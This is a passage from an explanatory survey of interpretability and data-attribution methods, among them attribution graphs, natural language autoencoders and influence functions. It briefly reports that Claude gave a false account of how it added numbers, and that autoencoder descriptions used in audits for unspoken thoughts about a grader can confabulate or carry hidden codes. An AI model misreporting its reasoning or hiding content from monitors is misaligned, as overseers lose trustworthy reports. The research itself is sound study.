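Researchers test the components of a proposed circuit together. To find out whether the circuit is sufficient, they run the original prompt but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from the contrast prompt. If the score stays close to 4, the circuit can produce the behaviour without information about the changed word from the rest of the model. To check whether the circuit is necessary, they replace only the circuit's activations. If it is necessary, the score should fall towards −1.

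These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the word "Australia" forward to a later layer. That layer may need both heads or only one. The table shows how changing only head A affects the invented score.

| What the later layer needs | Clean activation of A in the contrast run | Contrast activation of A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | 4 | 4 |
| Both heads | −1 | −1 |

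If either head is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who only removed components one by one would miss it. If the layer needs both, A is necessary but not sufficient, and restoring components one by one would miss it. Testing components in pairs would solve the problem in this example, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and some behaviours may have three or more backups.

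Because of backups, one behaviour can also have several circuits. When either head is enough, A and B each pass the sufficiency test alone, and neither is smaller or more accurate than the other. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that such ambiguity is widespread in networks small enough to check every candidate. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could fit several interpretations.

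Several circuits exist partly because the search is for the smallest sufficient set of components. Both heads are active on the original prompt, so a full description of the run would include both. Having several interpretations of a single circuit is a more serious problem, because two researchers could agree on every component and still describe different algorithms, much as in the dispute over clock and pizza networks.

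The result of a trace also depends on the size of the units examined. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for circuits using units of several sizes at once, down to individual neurons. It reports that many neurons were irrelevant to the task even though they belonged to components that coarser methods had identified as important.

### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) addresses this by rebuilding the model's computation out of features and producing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one token.

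The researchers first build a replacement model, in which a separately trained network takes over from the multi-layer perceptrons. This network, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. But it predicts what the perceptrons will output from what enters them, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. Each feature reads the activations x at one layer and can add to the predicted perceptron output y at that layer and every later one:

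features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = threshold(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

predicted output at layer ℓ: y_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the squared difference between predicted and real outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features switched off. The threshold sets weak features to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 of them active on an average token, but its reconstruction error was still 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

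To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and position equal to the amount the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

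With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and every term in the sum becomes an edge of the graph:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose, for illustration, that a feature receives 1.0 and 0.6 from two earlier features and 0.4 from an error term. Its total input is 2.0, and a fifth of that has no explanation. To measure indirect influence, the researchers ignore signs, scale the inputs of each node to add up to 1, and multiply the shares along each path. If this feature supplies half of the input to the final answer, the source that gave it 1.0 has an influence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by this route. With all the shares in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

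A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by deleting nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the usual settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces how much of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group related features by hand. For example, in a graph for completing an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the task.

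Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In one representative graph, the words of the prompt accounted for 61% of the influence on the output and error terms for 39%. Ameisen and colleagues also gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

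Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why the head attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it similarly showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the answer. A later extension of the method also traces which features direct attention.

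A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured how much other features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic, because the method holds activations at preset values in the layers where researchers intervene. A change in the model's answer is therefore better evidence than a change in a nearby feature.

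The choice of replacement model affects the graph too. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven features, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen in stages.

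Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe in detail come from those successes.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check what a feature responds to on every pair of two-digit numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for "36+59=" contained several parallel paths. One path estimated the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. Another path computed the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed a feature for that pair of digits, which fed one for sums ending in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

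Interventions supported this account. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, which disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

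Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. Its output described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. To check that the model had not switched methods, they traced the calculation again in the longer prompt and found the same kinds of features as before. The model had evidently used a different method from the one it described. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out an additional step that resembles carrying. But the interventions show that the parallel paths affected the result, and the model's description mentioned neither path.

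Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do addition through a separate process. That would account for the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation, but an attribution graph cannot test this claim because it is about training.

### Natural language autoencoders

Reading an attribution graph takes a good deal of time and skill. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that describes activations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives a prompt with an activation inserted in place of one token and writes a short description.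 The reconstructor reads only that description and predicts the original activation. Training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, reads passages that break off partway and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses when given the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses. Next, in reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning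 from the new descriptions.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A value of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, for example, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the description.

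Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description is relevant to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the activation contained a plan for the rhyme, but it does not support the other claims in the description.

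Anthropic uses such descriptions when it audits models before release, for instance to look for a model's unspoken thoughts about a grader. They are useful early in an investigation, when researchers don't yet know which contrast input to try. But each description covers only the content of one activation. It does not show which earlier steps produced that content or what algorithm the model is running, so researchers still need patching or an attribution graph to test a hypothesis drawn from it.

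### Whether the descriptions are true

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

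The descriptions contain many false claims, which researchers call confabulations. For the couplet, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims against the text the model had processed and found that claims about broad themes were correct more often than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and look for independent confirmation. They could check only claims about the text, because they have no comparable record for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

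A robustness test later in 2026 showed that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction even when most of its claims about the text are false. Researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and altered the guesses used in the warm start. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps. In another, Claude supplied deliberately false guesses. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 explained by one trained from ordinary guesses, but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning had reduced the ordinary autoencoder's share of true claims to that level from 21% after the warm start.

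The two autoencoders probably had nearly the same score partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the passage still scored 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's comparable run, and even its ordinary autoencoder made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to larger models, but the main finding doesn't depend on them, since the two autoencoders differed about tenfold in how often they were right.

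Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by editing the descriptions. Using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing the description did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score depended on the gist and hardly at all on particular facts. The 2% is a lower bound because the test often missed information known to be in the activation.

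In small artificial settings where the correct description was known exactly, Dingeto also found private codes made of false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. A separately trained reconstructor used them much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing their descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This makes a code in the choice of words unlikely, but a code made of false claims remains possible because a faithful translation preserves those claims.

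False claims can also come from the verbaliser's general knowledge, since it is itself a capable language model. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions from earlier verbalisers often reflected the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than that of the model under study.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closest to a reply in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, although they do not directly address the test with false guesses. They asked Qwen3-8B about a text's author, such as their age group or native language, or about when a book was written. The model received either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of the activations the text had produced in the model. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, so the descriptions must contain useful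 information despite their errors.

Bazzani and Mossing also added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. This made the descriptions vague when applied throughout training, but applying it only in a short final stage substantially raised the accuracy of checkable claims with little loss elsewhere. This answers part of the criticism, but the judge can score only claims it can verify from the text. Training the verbaliser to be accurate about the text might also make it more accurate about the model's reasoning, but nobody has yet shown this.

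Their results on a question about causes were less encouraging. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge used the descriptions to decide whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They had established whether the mark was the cause by removing it and running the model again, which remains the more direct method.

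### Other prompts and the data behind a circuit

A circuit that explains one prompt may not explain another, because an attribution graph uses the error terms and attention patterns of a single run, and both change with the input. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The model used different features in different contexts, even for a word that seems to need only one simple feature.

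Some parts of a circuit do recur. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. That year is the sum of the volume number and the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A researcher can build a case for a general mechanism by repeating such interventions on varied prompts, but the choice of prompts matters. Rare inputs can reveal differences that don't show up on ordinary ones, as the long lists did for the sorting networks.

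Training data affects a model's output only through the weights, so patching, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders cannot identify the training data that built a circuit. The feature for 6 and 9 could have formed from arithmetic exercises, tables of measurements, journal citations or a mixture of them. Researchers name a feature by looking at passages that activate it, which are easy to mistake for its sources. In Anthropic's studies, these passages came from public datasets that the researchers ran through the finished model. A passage can activate a feature without having helped to create it, and the model may never have trained on that passage.

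## Errors from using one kind of evidence for the other kind of claim

People make an error when they use evidence about a model's computation to support a claim about its training data, or the reverse. Mistaking the passages that activate a feature for the feature's sources is one example. The field's vocabulary makes this error easy to make, because "attribution" can mean citing a source that supports an answer, or crediting the answer to training examples, parts of the prompt, or components of the model.

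*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution means looking for sources that support an output, and contributive attribution means looking for training sources that influenced the model to produce it. Both give a list of pairs (z, s), each matching a piece of the output z with a source s whose score v(z, s) reaches some cutoff. They differ mainly in what the score measures. If a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, a corroborative score could measure whether a source implies that figure, while a contributive score could measure whether the source led the model to give it. An astronomy page that appeared after training can corroborate the answer but can't have contributed to it.

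Some users need both kinds of evidence. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a legal document written by a model. Corroborative sources help the user check that the document follows local law, and contributive sources show which training documents the model's text borrows from. A developer who wants to remove the source of a false answer needs to find training documents that both influenced the answer and state the falsehood.

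Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, call their task training data attribution, but they rank documents by how well they support a response. They further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked the models questions that the articles answer. For each response, a method had to find the article or a faithful rewrite among many candidates, including "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but lack the facts needed for the answer. The best method placed a correct document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the strongest text-search methods.

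The facts are invented, so the models could hardly have learned them anywhere else. This makes support a better guide to causes here than on ordinary web text. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim. An anti-document might have helped a model answer by strengthening its associations with an invented name, but a good ranking by their standard puts that document low.

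### Shared techniques and different questions

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study the other three kinds of attribution together. The methods come from separate research communities but use the same techniques, as these examples from the survey show.

| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Model components |
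|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and measure the effect | Cover part of an image with a grey square | Leave out an example and retrain | Patch an activation |
| Estimate the effect from gradients | Gradient with respect to the input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to many changes | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Because the methods overlap, an improvement to one may carry over to another. Shapley values, which divide credit among the players of a game, already have versions for all three kinds of attribution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers could also try analyzing model components with the second-order curvature methods behind influence functions. They conclude that the three kinds of attribution differ mainly in perspective.

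The questions differ despite their shared mathematics because each column changes a different variable. The line y = wx, fitted earlier to the points (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 6), has a weight of 12/7 and predicts 3.43 at x = 2. Setting the input to zero changes the prediction to 0, while leaving out the third point and refitting changes it to 2.40. Fitting the same kind of line to the single point (7, 12) also gives a weight of 12/7. This new model responds to every input exactly as the old one does, even though (3, 6) was not in its training data, so experiments on the input cannot show which training set was used.

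Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three kinds of method compute gradients for different purposes, and they describe the resulting information as complementary. Their case for unity is therefore a good reason to share techniques, but not to use a result from one kind of method to answer a question that belongs to another.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues require mechanistic analysis to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening, for example by removing or patching a component. In their view, data attribution meets neither criterion, since its methods mostly use gradients or text search and ignore the internal computation. They include it anyway because researchers increasingly use the two in sequence, studying the internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then checking it with data attribution or a search of the training text.

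The exclusion is reasonable, but the second criterion fits awkwardly because counterfactual retraining is an intervention and does support causal claims, though only about the data. The chain is sound only if each step supports its own part of the conclusion, and the following three inferences do not meet this condition.

### Inferring where an answer is computed from influence scores

An influence score is a sum over the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate each layer's share. Finding that most of the score comes from the middle layers does not show that the model computes the answer there.

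Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, studied which layers give the most useful influence scores. They added wrong labels to the training data for several language tasks, fine-tuned four models, and calculated scores from different groups of layers. For each group, they removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores for helpfulness, retrained, and compared the models' accuracy. They found that in the larger models, early and middle attention layers usually worked better than the embedding layer, which turns tokens into their first lists of numbers and which earlier research had recommended.

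The best layers to use also depended on the model and the method. In RoBERTa-Large, which has 24 layers, DataInf did best with the last six and TracIn with the embeddings. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, DataInf did best with layers 8 to 15, counting from zero. In a small Llama model, no group of layers beat removing examples at random.

How the scores were combined also mattered. Averaging lets a few very large scores dominate, so Vitel and Chhabra tried a voting scheme in which each validation example and layer gives the most votes to the training example scored least helpful, fewer to the next, and so on. TracIn scores from Mistral's final classification layer rose from twelfth to joint first among the combinations of layer and method when voting replaced averaging. The model itself hadn't changed, so the ranking can't show where it computes its answers.

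A simpler case shows why the inference fails in principle. Suppose a developer freezes every layer except the last and fine-tunes the model on movie reviews. The reviews can only have changed the last layer, so all their influence lies there, even if the frozen layers perform nearly all the computation needed to interpret a new review. A layer's share of the score depends on how training changed its weights and how those changes affect the output, so it does not measure how much of the computation the layer performs.

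Vitel and Chhabra do not claim to have located the computation, but they note that their results agree with knowledge-editing research, which uses a form of activation patching to find the layers that encode a fact and also tends to find middle layers. The agreement is suggestive, but the RoBERTa results favor late layers and embeddings, and classifying sentences is a different task from recalling facts. Vitel and Chhabra's retraining experiments support the narrower claim that some layers' scores are better for finding bad training examples. To learn whether those layers also compute the answer, someone would have to patch their activations.

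### Inferring what created a feature from the texts that activate it

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an automated way to name neurons. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated the neuron most and wrote a description, then used only that description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that did not. The average score for the neurons of a sparse model was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. This is good evidence about what the neurons respond to, but it provides no evidence about which training texts produced them, because the test varied the input while the weights stayed fixed.

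A feature can have top-activating texts even when the model it comes from was never trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that text produced in transformers with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models, although only the autoencoders had learned from text. A random network still gives each word its own consistent starting activation, which may be enough for some features to respond to recognisable kinds of text.

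In a trained model, the texts that activate a feature most strongly probably overlap with the texts that shaped it, but there are reasons to expect differences. A feature that responds to Texas and not to other states may owe its precision to passages about Oklahoma, which no longer activate it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the gradient from a training token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Other things being equal, a token predicted with probability 0.99 produces a gradient a fiftieth as large as one predicted with probability 0.5. If a feature helps the model predict its top-activating texts with confidence, those texts now have little effect on the weights. They may have had a large effect while the feature was forming, but activations in the finished model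 don't show whether they did.

### Inferring the cause of an output from a matching document

A document that states the model's answer is a likely cause of that answer, and some benchmarks count it as the cause without testing whether it is. The fact-tracing test in *TRAK*'s evaluation is based on the premise that the model should have learned each new fact from the abstracts that express it, so an attribution method scores well by finding those abstracts. A method that correctly found another cause would score lower.

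Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption for word-for-word matches in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that each model could finish exactly when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion weights yielded 151,598 such passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models, which could still finish up to 40% of them. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and a larger share of the passages the models could still finish were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

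Most passages disappeared from the model's output when their exact copies were removed from the training data, but many survived. All the surviving passages that were looked up had near-duplicates in the data, so an exact copy wasn't necessary to produce them. A match is a reasonable lead, but it can't show whether a particular output would disappear if the matching copy were removed.

Failing to find a match can also mislead. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on damaged versions of a text, for example with half the tokens replaced at random, and even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce the original. A search of that fine-tuning data for long word-for-word matches would have found none.

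For facts and grammar, a document can also contribute without containing the answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models, one on all the data and one without the sentences that showed a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. They then checked whether influence scores picked out the removed sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

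Some of those examples may be errors of the scoring method, while others may be indirect causes. How much models learn indirectly is still in dispute. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned the construction, apparently from related constructions. They also cite a contrary result by Oba and colleagues, whose models learned the grammar of invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

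The gap between support and influence may be narrowing. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that, for a model with 8 billion weights, ordinary text search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact, but that support and influence agreed more closely as models improved. Nadkarni and colleagues add evidence that matching documents often affect what a model learns. When they altered documents chosen by BM25, a word-based search formula, and resumed training, the model learned less. Altering the same number of documents chosen by a neural search engine had less effect. Because they had changed the matching documents, they could draw a causal conclusion about those documents as a group.

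### Checking which variable the evidence changed

A reader can catch all three errors by identifying which variable would change the result if the claim were true (the training data, an activation or the input) and then checking whether the evidence comes from changing that variable.

| Claim | Variable | Evidence that changes it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the answer from this document | Training data | Retraining without the document | The document contains the answer |
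| These texts created the feature | Training data | Retraining without them and looking for the feature | They activate the feature strongly |
| The model computes the answer in layer 12 | Activations | Patching layer 12 | Layer 12 has high influence scores |
| The answer depends on this word in the prompt | Input | Changing the word and running the model again | Training documents pair the word with the answer |

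The check is useful for methods that mix the two kinds of evidence. One of the ranking methods in *DataDignity* records the average activation a model produces while reading a candidate document. It then estimates whether moving the model's activations in that direction would make the observed answer more likely. The variable here is an activation, so a document the model never trained on could get a high score. The method may help an auditor find supporting documents, but it can't show that the model learned from them.

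Barez and colleagues also claim too much when they present word-for-word search of the training data as a way to learn whether a model used rote memorization to answer a question. That is a claim about the model's computation, and a search does not test it by changing any of the model's activations. Asking a model how it added two numbers has the same problem, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account when asked.

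Evidence about the right variable can still be weak. Influence functions and attribution patching estimate the effect of a change without making it, so their estimates need confirmation from actual retraining or patching. The size of the change also has to fit the claim, because removing one of many documents that state a fact may have no effect. Changing the training data or the input alters many activations at once, so neither experiment can show that a particular component was responsible.

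The check doesn't apply to corroborative claims, because they don't imply that changing anything would alter the output. Reading a page is enough to find out whether it supports the figure for the moon's diameter.

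## Telling whether an answer was recalled or worked out

People who say that a model memorized an answer may mean either of two things, and either can be true without the other. They may mean that the question and its answer were in the training data, which is a claim about data provenance. They may also mean that the model retrieved the answer from its weights instead of deriving it from the question, which is a claim about computational provenance.

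| | The model looks up the answer | The model works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer are in the training data | A small model recites the solution to a maths problem that appeared hundreds of times in its training text | A network that has learned the rule for modular addition applies it to a sum from its training set |
| Question is not in the training data | A model gets a familiar question in new wording and retrieves the answer it learned with the old wording | The same network adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training set |

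### Grokking

In grokking, a network's computation changes while its training data stay the same. In a 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (modular addition). Every training step used the whole training set, which contained about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After thousands more steps, it answered nearly all of those correctly too.

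Suppose the training set included 60 + 70 modulo 113. The network gives the right answer, 17, both early and late in training. Early on, it has stored the answer to that particular pair. Later, it combines angles on circles, which works for any pair. Someone with only the full training set and the network's answer could not tell which method it had used.

Nanda and colleagues could tell whether the network had recalled an answer or worked it out because they had identified which wave frequencies the general method uses. When they removed those frequencies from the output scores, early checkpoints still did well on the training pairs, but the answers of later checkpoints were ruined. The general method began to form well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, so for a while the network contained both memorized answers and the general method, and an answer could depend on either or both.

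Retraining without 60 + 70 should also separate the two cases. A network stopped early would probably get the sum wrong, but a fully trained one should get it right, as it does with other pairs it has never seen. So if an answer depends heavily on its own training example, that is indirect evidence that the model looked it up. The inference can fail, because a retrained model might work out an answer that the original looked up. A model can also look up an answer from near-copies after the exact text is removed, as Liu and colleagues found when they deleted passages from training data.

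### The documents behind an answer

Retraining a large language model for every question is infeasible, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC influence functions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to estimate how much each answer depends on individual training documents. They reasoned that if a model recalls its answers, each answer should depend strongly on a few documents specific to that question. If it applies a general method, many documents should each contribute a little, and the same documents should help with every question of that type.

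The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. The maths questions covered slopes of lines for both models, plus two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. They then scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each answer.

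A document's influence on the answer to one slope question predicted its influence on another well, but most factual questions showed no such pattern. Documents also tended to have less influence on maths answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

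The top documents for maths questions often showed a method instead. For the smaller model, 16 of the 20 slope questions had a document among the top 100 that explained how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. For the larger model, all 20 did. One such document was a JavaScript function containing the formula (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1).

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found answers to intermediate steps in documents outside the 500 most influential. The model could have memorized those answers, but the documents containing them had little influence on its responses.

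The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents might lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant. They also tried control questions that looked like the maths questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no influence shared between the two sets.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured influence on the whole written solution. Much of a solution consists of phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", and a document can gain influence because the model learned that wording from it. The researchers found that formatting accounted for some of the shared influence. Their results are good evidence that the models learned to write step-by-step solutions from documents that demonstrate procedures, but weaker evidence about how a model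 gets from 7 − 4 to 3 within one step, where it might still recall the answer.

Even for factual questions, a model does not always recall the answer from a passage that states it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, researchers scored all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-weight model's training data. To test the top passages for each fact, they trained the finished model on one passage for a single extra step and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages chosen by their influence method raised that probability by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages chosen by text search. Text search was still better at finding passages that state the fact, scoring 0.687 to the influence method's 0.338 on a scale where 1 means the first result always states it.

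Many of the influential passages matched only part of a name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The researchers suggest that the model guesses here from associations, such as those between names and nationalities. For a question about someone's native language, the top passage gave only the person's birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. A model can therefore guess a fact correctly even if no training document contains it.

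But the extra training step measures how training on a passage once more would change the finished model. A passage may have taught the model a fact and still have little effect now, because the model has since learned that fact so well. The researchers suspect that this happened with the most common facts. Their results therefore don't show that the model learned its facts mainly from passages that don't state them.

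### Removing the weights that recitation needs

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC, the approximation to the loss curvature that underlies EK-FAC influence functions, to find the parts of a model's weights that it uses to recite training text. They then removed those parts and tested what the model could still do.

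The loss on a memorized passage curves sharply in certain directions because a small change to the weights in those directions disrupts the model's recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature nearly vanishes when averaged over many passages. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for 999 others has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction that serves a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 passages has an average of 1. Researchers can therefore look for memorized text in directions with low average curvature.

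K-FAC's two small matrices for a layer supply two sets of directions, u from the gradients and v from the activations. The layer's weight matrix W is then a sum of simple components:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The curvature of each component is λ_i × μ_j, the product of the strengths of its two directions. In the multi-layer perceptrons of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

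Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of them and 16.1% of a set of famous quotations. The edit harmed other abilities to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
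| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

When the prompt includes a source text, the model can find the answer there, but otherwise it has to rely on its weights. Accuracy fell more without a source text, which suggests that the edit damaged the model's stored facts more than its ability to read. The drop was largest for rare kinds of fact. Accuracy fell by 78% on who runs a company, but changed by only a few percentage points on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city.

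The damage could be as narrow as a single calculation. In one problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and got all three numbers right, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260.

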